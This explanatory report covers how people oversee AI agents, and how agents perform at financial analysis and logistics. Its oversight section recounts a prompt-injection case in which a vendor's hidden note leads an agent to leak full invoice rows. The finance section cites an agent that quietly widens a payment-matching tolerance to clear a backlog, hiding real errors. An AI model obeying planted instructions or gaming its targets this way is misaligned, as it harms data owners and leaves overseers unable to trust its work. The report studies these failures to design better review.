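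In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through planted instructions. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

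### Plans, commands and evidence

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan is written in ordinary language and involves choices that the user has opinions about, while a command may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a one-line command that looks routine but runs whatever code is hidden in a script. The paper examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

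The difference in rejection rates suggests that people engage with plans. It doesn't prove that they catch more errors in them, since a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another. A company can encourage reviewers to engage by asking them to check a plan's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who checked assumptions judged AI-written plans and drafts more accurately than those who considered "what if" questions or received no prompt.

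Better evidence can also help reviewers decide whether to approve a single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request can't tell that anything is wrong.

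Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
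| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further improvement from arranging it better could be due to chance.

Suppose a clerk costs $45 an hour and one request in 100 is unsafe. Replacing the short description with the best display would add about $21 of the clerk's time per 100 requests and catch 0.3 more unsafe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe action costs more than about $70, though the clerk would also wrongly refuse about six more legitimate requests. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because people who know that many requests are unsafe probably look harder than people who rarely see one.

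A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using an agent that gathers information from the web, a common part of research. In one task, they had to find how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

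### Rules that users write in advance

Users could instead decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and purchases. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, or actions that went beyond the instructions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

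One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and escalated ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

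| | Approve every action | Model escalates some actions | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average requests for approval | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent asked. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Both private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule for private data would have stopped them without blocking any required work, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

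Yan couldn't determine why people who had written rules approved more overreach. Perhaps they felt the rules already protected them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so this feeling is a poor guide to how well a permission system works.

Some of these approvals weren't really mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But with that action excluded, participants who set their own rules still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% among those who reviewed every action. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

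In the second group, the model escalated every overreaching action, and people then approved 46% of them. Escalating an action to a person helps only if the person decides better than the system would have by blocking it.

### Experts reviewing finished work

Analysts and researchers usually review finished work, not single actions. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is a well-known problem in this kind of review. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an example from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

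People trained to evaluate AI output still miss some of its errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who received advice with planted errors on three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower overall than those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

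Targeted warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each piece of advice, based on three other models' judgments. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice. Unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, a warning about a particular case shows the reviewer where to look.

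Specialists can also improve on an AI's work. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually identify such statements and that using AMIE together with cardiologists leads to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% can reflect only the false statements that cardiologists noticed, but the study is a good reason not to generalize the results for approval clicks to all expert review.

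The evidence from finance is thinner. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers considered an auditor's recommended value for a patent. Managers at companies that used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to the recommendation when the evidence came from AI than when it came from a person. This shows that they trusted AI more, but not that they missed an error. In a more relevant study, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI analyses of marketing data and couldn't reliably find the errors, even after repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes. Holmstrom and Peters's *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* proposes experiments with auditors but contains no results.

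The most detailed account of how reviewers miss errors comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at four or five out of five.

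Most participants checked the work, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In the second half of the study, after participants had seen which of their earlier solutions had failed, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but their checks seem to have been better chosen. A company could therefore show reviewers what they have missed instead of just telling them to be careful.

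Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to catch errors. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. An accountant who has spent two years reviewing reconciliations without preparing any may struggle to spot an unusual one. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having them keep up their skills, which takes time that the company hoped to save.

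### Which reviews are worth paying for

A company gets the most from human review when it asks for few approvals, shows the reviewer the evidence, and places the review before work begins or just before an irreversible step. Approving routine, reversible actions one by one is rarely worthwhile. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that it also uses up reviewers' attention: a system that escalates 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that escalates five, because reviewers miss the dangerous action among the others.

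Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. A person who reviewed all 1,000 as accurately as Anthropic's testers did would stop, on average, fewer than one of the five. An automated check with the error rates Anthropic measured on real actions would flag about eight actions, four dangerous and four harmless. If the company blocked all eight, it would stop four of the five dangerous actions but lose the four harmless ones. If it instead sent the eight to a person who judged them as accurately as the volunteers with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, it would stop about three of the dangerous actions and allow about three of the harmless ones.

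These figures come from different kinds of work, so their exact values mean little. But they suggest that a company should block flagged actions when a mistake would be very harmful, and ask a person when refusing useful work would be worse. Reviewing the plan first is worthwhile because one decision can guide many actions, but the actions still need checking later because the agent may depart from the plan.

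None of these experiments tested accounts clerks or freight planners in their own jobs. A company with 25 clerks who each approve 400 payments a week could run such a test on them in two weeks. It would plant an error in 1% of the payments and, before any money moved, block those that a clerk had approved. Each clerk would spend one week reviewing every payment and one week reviewing only those that an automated check had flagged or that would go to a new account, with the evidence shown beside each payment. About half the clerks would review every payment in the first week, and the rest would do so in the second. The company would also run the automated check alone on the same payments.

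This would give about 100 planted errors for each arrangement, enough to estimate a detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if some clerks were much better than others. The company should also record how long each review takes and how many correct payments the clerks refuse. A freight broker could run the same test on quotes by leaving out a fuel surcharge or changing a delivery date, and hold each quote until the result was recorded.

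The planted errors have to resemble the ones agents make. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents on financial spreadsheets, found that misreading or poor judgment caused 85% of the strongest agents' wrong attempts. A test that planted only broken formulas would therefore be too easy. Lijo warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, so a second team should also carefully recheck a random sample of ordinary payments.

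The company can stop asking clerks to approve every payment if they add as little to the automated check as Anthropic's testers did. If the clerks catch errors that the check misses, such as a suspicious change of bank details, the company should keep them reviewing those payments and try to write down what they know.

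## How well agents do financial analysis

A financial analyst finds figures in company filings, adjusts and compares them, builds a model and recommends a decision. Agents find figures fairly well but do the later steps much less reliably. The most detailed public evidence comes from version 2 of *Finance Agent*, a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Its 927 questions about public companies, reviewed by financial experts, require the skill of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst.

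An agent has two hours for each question and six tools: a search of US company filings, a web search, a page downloader, a way to query the downloaded pages, a calculator and a history of share prices. Vals AI scores models on 450 private questions and runs each model three times.

Each question has a list of checks. Some are "dealbreakers", the facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must get right. An answer that fails any dealbreaker scores zero, however good the rest is, while an answer that misses only smaller points gets partial credit. Under the stricter all-pass score, an answer counts only if it passes every check.

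On October 29, 2026, the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.40% with partial credit. The best all-pass score was 55.79%, so even the best agent got something wrong on about 44% of the questions. Scores are rising quickly. *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide from the software vendor AllMind, lists a top score of 60.60% at the end of August. Vals AI has since replaced the test with version 2.1.

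| Step | Type of question | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising | Earnings analysis | 84.8% |
| | General qualitative questions | 83.4% |
| | General quantitative questions | 81.8% |
| | Market analysis | 79.7% |
| | Disclosure analysis | 74.5% |
| Adjusting and comparing | Adjustments to reported figures | 60.5% |
| | Comparable companies | 52.0% |
| | Precedents (past takeovers) | 49.8% |
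| Modelling | Financial modelling | 34.5% |

Different models lead in different rows, so a company that uses a single agent should expect somewhat lower scores overall. Every question also has one unambiguous answer, unlike many real assignments.

### Finding the figures

An earlier and easier version of the test, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, includes a typical retrieval question about how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. The agent has to find two annual reports, add up three months of purchases in each and calculate the change. The published answer, which is correct, is a fall of 78.72%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827. An analyst with the page numbers could confirm this in two minutes.

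The same answer also gives higher share prices as the main reason for the fall, which the question didn't require and which is doubtful. Multiplying each month's purchases by the average price shows that Netflix spent about $2.5 billion in the 2023 quarter and $0.9 billion a year later. If it had spent $2.5 billion again, the higher prices would have reduced the number of shares by about 42%, not 79%. The answer still received full marks because the expected answer covered only the share counts and the percentage. A reviewer who checked only those figures would miss the problem with the explanation.

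A question about the health insurer Centene shows how similar a fluent wrong answer can be to a right one. American health insurers generally have to spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care and rebate the difference if they fall short. The agent has to work out whether Centene owed a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. In the example Vals AI publishes, the agent divides medical costs by premium revenue and gets 86.22% for 2020 and 91.92% for 2025. Its conclusion, which passes every check, is that Centene as a whole owed nothing and came closer in 2020.

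Centene also reports a larger revenue figure, which includes income from services. Dividing by that figure gives 83.11% for 2020, below the 85% minimum. An agent that used this figure would have reported that a rebate was due, with correct arithmetic and genuine inputs. A reviewer would catch the error only by knowing which kind of revenue the rule refers to.

The agent's "No" is correct, but an analyst who copied only that line into a report would mislead the reader. The rules apply to individual plans, not to the company as a whole, and Centene had a liability of $294 million at the end of 2025 for plans that had fallen short. The agent explains this in a note below its answer.

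Errors at this stage do little harm if someone finds them before using the figure, and checking is quick. Suppose an analyst who costs $60 an hour needs two minutes to compare a figure with its source. If the agent is wrong 18% of the time and the comparison catches 90% of the errors, checking pays for itself once missing an error costs about $12 more than correcting it. Errors in most client-report figures would cost more than that. Long legal documents take more effort to check, and agents also read them less reliably. On Vals AI's *CorpFin*, a test of how well models understand credit agreements, the best score in August 2026 was 73.19%.

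### Adjusting and comparing

Analysts often value a company by looking at what investors pay for similar companies, or what buyers paid in past takeovers. They first have to make the figures comparable, for example by adding lease obligations that one company discloses only in a footnote. The best models score only about 50% on questions about this kind of valuation.

When an agent makes a mistake in financial analysis, the final number usually still looks plausible. Suppose an agent overlooks the leases of several comparable companies and concludes that they sell for eight times their annual earnings instead of nine. Eight is an ordinary multiple, so it wouldn't alarm anyone, but if the company being valued earns $50 million a year, the agent has undervalued it by $50 million.

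The reviewer therefore has to check whether the agent chose the right companies and made the same adjustments to each. That takes longer than checking a single figure, but much of it becomes routine if the agent lists every adjustment with its source and notes any company where it found nothing to adjust.

### Right formulas, wrong numbers

Financial models involve the longest chains of calculation, and agents do worst on them. One of Vals AI's example tasks is to build a discounted cash flow model, which values a company by estimating its future cash and converting each amount to its value today. Claude Opus 4.7 passed most of the checks in 12 turns. GPT 5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, took 34 turns and failed most of them, although its numbers came close to the correct ones. Strict grading may exaggerate the harm of near misses, since a valuation 1% too high rarely changes a decision, but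 errors that leave the total almost right are also the hardest to notice.

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests agents on whole spreadsheets. Financial experts wrote 103 tasks, each of which would take a person at least five hours, and built a correct workbook for each. The agent does every task twice, first by filling in a copy of the correct workbook with the values and formulas removed, and then by building a workbook from scratch. Software compares the first version with the correct workbook cell by cell, and an AI judge checks the second version's numbers, formulas and presentation.

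On October 20, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of Claude's financial models that were ready to use, and Vals AI warns that a high score represents "substantial but incomplete work". Partial credit also helps explain why the best AI models score about 70% on discounted cash flow models here, but only 34.5% on financial modelling in Finance Agent, where one wrong key number can reduce the score to zero. The 70% figure is the better guide for an analyst who will repair the draft, and the 34.5% figure for one who wants to use the valuation as it stands.

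Working from scratch, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, passed 87% and 61%, so the gap has hardly narrowed. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. The earlier valuation that used an outdated share count would have passed the formula checks.

A reviewer who checks only the structure is therefore checking what agents already do well. The reviewer would do better to start with the numbers the agent typed in. One of the benchmark's sample tasks requires these to be in blue, with a source on each input tab, as is common in banking, so they are easy to find. If a model has 40 such numbers and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. Comparing all 40 with their sources might take 40 minutes.

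The reviewer can then test the formulas by changing one or two inputs and checking that the results move as they should. Neither step shows whether the assumptions are sensible. No filing gives a company's growth rate for 2031, so someone has to judge whether 6% a year is realistic.

Mistakes also spread further in some financial models than in others. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of customer data, where an error tends to affect one part of the workbook. It scored 70% on models of leveraged buyouts, which are purchases of companies made mostly with borrowed money. In these models, each year's debt depends on the year before. An agent's draft can still save time. Claude Fable 5.1 took about half an hour and cost $16 per task, so an analyst who spends two hours checking the draft and one hour repairing it saves at least two hours.

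### From analysis to recommendation

Agents still write weaker research reports than professional analysts do. AllMind's guide describes a test of complete reports, Deep FinResearch Bench, in which the analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and agents scored 2.31.

It is harder to measure whether an agent's investment advice makes money. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* describes two problems with testing an agent on old data to see how its choices would have performed. Recent text in the model's training data may reveal which companies did well. Also, once many investors use similar agents, prices adjust and the old patterns may disappear.

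The paper proposes a live test in which AI systems have to explain how share prices move around earnings announcements using only what was public at the time. This prevents a model from relying on what happened later. But explaining a price movement as it happens is easier than predicting it, so a good score wouldn't show that an agent can trade at a profit.

### What firms let agents do

Banks have started with back-office work. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY and DBS use agents there without giving them full autonomy. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails BNY overnight New York time about an unsettled transfer, an agent can read the message and find the records. *Banks should not count humans out in adoption of agentic AI* (Geeraerts, 2026) gives a software vendor's view that banks may first find the right balance between people and agents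 in post-trade work, such as matching and settling trades.

Reconciliation is a sensible place to begin, because the two parties to a trade keep separate records and a mistake usually shows up as a difference between them. But the agent can still hide the difference. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its goal, and that the consequences can build up unnoticed. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of unmatched payments might start accepting differences of up to $50, which would clear the backlog but also remove the evidence of real errors. The bank should set the permitted difference in software that the agent can't change.

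Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, interviewed Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software to banks and insurers. Wehmeyer describes an insurance claims process in which an agent extracts information from the documents and compares it with the customer's coverage. The insurer's fixed rules then settle routine claims, and a person handles unusual ones. The same arrangement suits invoices. An agent can read an invoice in a foreign language, while ordinary software checks the amount against the purchase order.

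The same software could decide most expense claims. An agent would read the receipt and identify the type of expense, and a fixed rule would apply the limit for hotels or meals. If the company pays a claim by mistake, it can usually deduct the money from the employee's next reimbursement.

People still edit the presentations and spreadsheets that agents produce. OpenAI describes how Model ML's agents draft investment committee decks and complete workbooks for finance professionals, who are supposed to focus on matters of judgment, such as refining the assumptions. The benchmark results suggest that they should also check the inputs.

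Payments are much more restricted. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the largest American banks now block agents that use a customer's login. Outside agents can see accounts but can't move money on their own. One reason for caution is that banks have not designed their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer, according to two industry leaders cited in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026). A bank that sees an unusual payment at 3 a.m. may not be able to tell whether the customer's agent or a thief made it.

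These limits apply to agents from outside the bank. A company can still let its own agent prepare a payment file for an employee to release. It can also give permission in advance instead of reviewing each payment. Terminal 3, for example, lets its agent run payroll within a transfer limit that a director sets each month.

Asset managers use agents for research and are exploring them for trading. *Agentic AI for Financial Applications*, a survey from the asset manager Amundi, covers portfolio management and autonomous trading, and compares systems from BlackRock and Man Group. The risks it lists include made-up information and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. An American brokerage that lets an agent trade must supervise it under FINRA's existing rules.

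Firms rarely publish how often their agents make mistakes in any of this work, so a company that copies a bank's procedure can't assume it will get the bank's results.

### Rules and tests around credit decisions

Wehmeyer argues that a bank should make credit decisions by combining an agent with reliable data, fixed rules and human review, rather than leaving them to the agent alone. If a bank never lends to businesses in a certain country, for instance, it should enforce that with a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time. The agent is useful for work that requires interpretation, such as gathering an applicant's debts from several documents.

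A fixed rule still depends on the facts the agent extracts. If the agent records the country of the applicant's parent company instead of the applicant's own, the rule can approve a loan it should have blocked. The same problem occurs in the spreadsheets when a correct formula uses a wrong number. The bank therefore has to test how accurately the agent extracts each fact, as well as whether the final decisions look reasonable.

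Wehmeyer recommends testing agents on past cases whose correct outcome is known before they handle new ones. A bank has thousands of such cases, so it doesn't have to wait years to see which loans default. But it can't tell whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the test shows little about an agent that approves people the bank used to turn down. The model may also have learned during training which large public companies later failed.

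After a successful test, banks and insurers often let an agent process a narrow group of simple cases automatically, then add more as it proves accurate. Their managers may then watch the automation rate, which Wehmeyer considers a poor measure of success. Suppose a lender with 1,000 applications a month raises its automation rate from 40% to 70% and saves $15,000 by avoiding 300 reviews at $50 each. If the agent approves one $100,000 loan that a person would have refused, and the lender recovers only half, the $50,000 loss is more than three times the saving.

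He also suggests watching the share of applications the agent approves, since a sudden change may reveal a problem. The override rate, or how often people correct the agent, can show what kinds of cases it gets wrong. But errors don't always show up in these figures. If an agent wrongly approves ten applicants and wrongly refuses ten others, the approval rate stays the same. And people can override only the cases they see, so the lender also needs to audit a random sample of those that went through automatically.

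The bank also has to be able to explain a decision months later. According to PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026), an interview with an executive at a payments technology company, a bank must be able to explain its confidence and defend the resulting decision before it removes a manual approval. A record of the documents the agent used, the facts it extracted and the rules that applied would help a great deal. Without one, the bank couldn't tell a refused applicant whether the refusal was due to their debts or a misread page.

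### An order for handing over financial work

The order in which tasks are handed to agents should depend on more than accuracy. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks also have to decide how far delegation extends, what an error would cost and who can intervene. These considerations and the evidence on accuracy suggest the following order for a typical finance department or bank.

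| Order | Work | What the agent may do without review | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval and reconciliation | Find figures and cite the page; match records that agree | Checks figures before anyone relies on them; resolves differences |
| 2 | Invoices and expense claims | Accept small ones that match an order or a written policy | Handles exceptions; audits a sample |
| 3 | Comparisons and financial models | Write drafts | Checks inputs, adjustments and assumptions before use |
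| 4 | Payments | Pay known accounts, up to a daily loss cap | Approves new accounts and changed bank details |
| 5 | Credit decisions | Decide simple cases within fixed rules, after passing a test | Decides the rest; audits a sample |
| 6 | Investment recommendations and trades | Propose | Decides |

Reconciliation and retrieval are the first financial tasks to hand to agents because the results are quick to check, not because agents do them almost perfectly. In Cho and Sun's test on financial questions, a release rule with a 5% error tolerance released only about a quarter of the answers without review.

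Financial models come before payments, even though agents make far more mistakes in them, because an analyst will review each draft before anyone uses it. Payments to known accounts can follow once agents match invoices well. If an agent overpays a regular supplier, the company can usually deduct the excess from the next invoice. It can't recover money from a fraudster that way, so a person needs to check any change of bank details, even when the amount is small.

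Loan approval comes later because a bad loan can look sound for a year or more, and by then the agent may have approved hundreds like it. A lender can limit the damage by capping the total value of loans the agent approves each month until the first ones have had time to go wrong.

Trading is the last financial task to hand to an agent because past data can't reliably show whether its judgment is good. Also, selling the shares doesn't fully undo a mistaken purchase. If an agent buys $1 million of the wrong shares and they fall 2% before anyone notices, the firm loses $20,000 plus trading costs. To test whether its agent can trade, a firm could record the agent's proposals for a year without acting on them, then compare them with its own managers' decisions.

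## How well agents run logistics

Some logistics companies already let agents act without review, because much of their work is small, similar cases. A freight broker, which finds trucks for companies with goods to ship, may price more than a thousand loads a day. A quote $100 too low costs the broker $100, and it finds out within days, when it pays the carrier. The broker also has staff who deal with late trucks and missing paperwork, so an agent can pass unusual cases to them.

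These advantages apply to single transactions. Agents are less reliable with standing policies, the rules that govern many transactions over weeks or months, such as what margin to charge or when to reorder stock.

### C.H. Robinson's quoting agent

C.H. Robinson, an American broker that manages 37 million shipments a year, has described its agents in some detail. Slides that C.H. Robinson presented in May 2026 show how it answers a customer who emails for a price:

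1. Beforehand, the account team, the employees who look after that customer, sets a pricing strategy.
2. The customer emails a request.
3. The agent reads the email, gets a price from the company's pricing engine and emails it back. This takes 32 seconds.
4. The account team gives feedback, which the company uses to refine later quotes.

Nobody approves a quote before it goes out. The account team sets the strategy in advance and looks at the results afterwards.

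C.H. Robinson's finance chief, Damon Lee, says in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* that the company's North American road freight division receives about 600,000 quote requests a year. Employees needed 17 to 20 minutes to answer each one and could handle only 60% to 65% of them. An AI agent answers them all, which adds 210,000 to 240,000 quotes a year. Much of the benefit may come from business the company used to miss. In October 2026 the company introduced agents for global freight, which cut quoting times from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

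Having people approve every quote might not cost much. At one minute each, 600,000 quotes a year would take 10,000 hours to review, or $450,000 at $45 an hour. If 1% of the quotes were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those, approval would pay for itself once a wrong quote cost more than about $94. Delay is a bigger problem than the expense, since a customer who writes at 2 a.m. might have to wait until morning. C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, believes that fast quotes lead customers to send more requests (Kahn, 2026, *Logistics company C.H. Robinson achieved a 45% productivity gain with AI agents*).

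Auditing a sample of quotes is cheaper than reviewing them all, but the broker has to choose the right sample, because customers are more likely to accept prices that are too low. Suppose that out of 1,000 quotes, the agent sets ten prices $200 too high and ten $200 too low. The errors average zero, but if customers accept six of the low prices and none of the high ones, the broker loses $1,200. The broker should therefore audit mainly accepted quotes and compare each price with what the carrier charged.

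### Missed pickups

C.H. Robinson also uses agents when a carrier hasn't confirmed a pickup. The agents handle shipments that share a truck with other companies' goods, where one missed pickup can delay the rest. One agent phones the carrier. If the driver has collected the goods, the system records the pickup time. If the goods weren't ready, a second agent works out the next step, and a person handles exceptions.

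C.H. Robinson (2026) reports that it has automated 95% of its checks on missed pickups, saving more than 350 hours of work a day, and that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%. This is a good task to hand over because each check has a factual answer and a mistake usually becomes clear when the next truck arrives. People also made mistakes when they did the checks. If they couldn't find out what had happened, they had another truck sent, and its driver often found that the goods still weren't ready or had already gone. But the 95% counts only checks, so a person may still have had to solve the problems they revealed.

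### What the 92% figure means

Jordan Kass, who runs C.H. Robinson's Managed Solutions group, says its AI Planner autonomously handles 92% of shipments for customers who pay the company to run their logistics (FreightWaves, *C.H. Robinson's next AI step*, June 2026). FreightWaves' *AI drive at C.H. Robinson making its way to its 4PL arm* notes that the company's accounts list the group under "All Other and Corporate", so the 92% doesn't describe the main brokerage business.

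The article doesn't define what it means for the Planner to drive a shipment. Food Logistics' *C.H. Robinson Launches AI-Powered Service for 24/7 Supply Chain Execution* describes the Planner as dozens of coordinated agents whose work includes tracking shipments, processing documents and auditing invoices. The claim could mean that no employee touched 92% of the shipments, or that the Planner moved them from step to step while employees solved problems.

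The first meaning would be impressive. The company's slides show seven kinds of agents, from quoting to settlement. If each handled one step and the steps were independent, each agent would have to finish its step without help almost 99% of the time for 92% of shipments to need no human work. That is possible for routine freight, but the second meaning seems more likely. A prospective customer should ask what share of shipments needed no human work.

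C.H. Robinson (2026) analysed the company's own truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026. It reports that when AI handled orders and appointments, shipments reached the market for trucks 11% faster and on-time pickups were 7% better. The agents may have handled easier shipments, however. The company doesn't appear to publish how often its agents misprice a load or how many charges customers dispute.

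Journalists have reported more about staffing, though their sources are still mostly company executives. Kahn writes that 11% to 14% of employees leave each year, and that agents have let the company leave their jobs unfilled. At that rate, a department that hired nobody would lose about 30% to 36% of its staff in three years. Bozeman credits AI with a 45% rise in productivity since 2022, and earnings per share have grown even though revenue fell by about 34%. But with a smaller staff, fewer people know what to do when an agent escalates a case.

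### Agents that order stock

Researchers have used simulations to test agents on standing policies. The best known is the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. All four pay to store unsold beer, plus a penalty for orders they can't fill. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A small change in demand often grows into huge swings in the factory's orders, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

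One cause is that players overlook beer already on its way and order it again. Agents do this too, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026).

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players in a supply chain game with agents and compared their results with those of more than 100 students. Without special preparation, agents using GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs than the students, and agents using Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, had 77% lower costs. But costs varied widely when the researchers repeated the same game 30 times.

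| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst game |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on simulated supply chains | 952 | 1,353 |

GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average and, judging by the reported savings, more than the students' average. With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied between games even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the model's ordering policy, which each new answer can repeat. A hard budget limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% because it stopped agents from ordering too much when they ran out of stock. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) is more encouraging. Its agents also produced the bullwhip effect, but their orders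 varied much less than people's.

Newer small models still have the problem. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three of them, including GPT-6 Luna, in a similar four-company chain. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then ordered in large batches, although frequent small orders cost no more. The variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in one run and 134 times in another run of the same game. The simulation blocked only nine of 864 decisions for exceeding limits on cash, capacity or truck space.

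Some orders were missing because a model failed to return an answer, which the simulation treated as an order of zero. A real company should decide beforehand what to do when a model doesn't answer, for example repeat last week's order.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a harder job. One agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chose among 1,372 products, ordered them about three days ahead and paid 35 yuan for each visit to a machine. The baseline was an ordinary program that estimated demand from the past 30 days and refilled the machines weekly.

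| Who ran the machines | Final net assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Ordinary program | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
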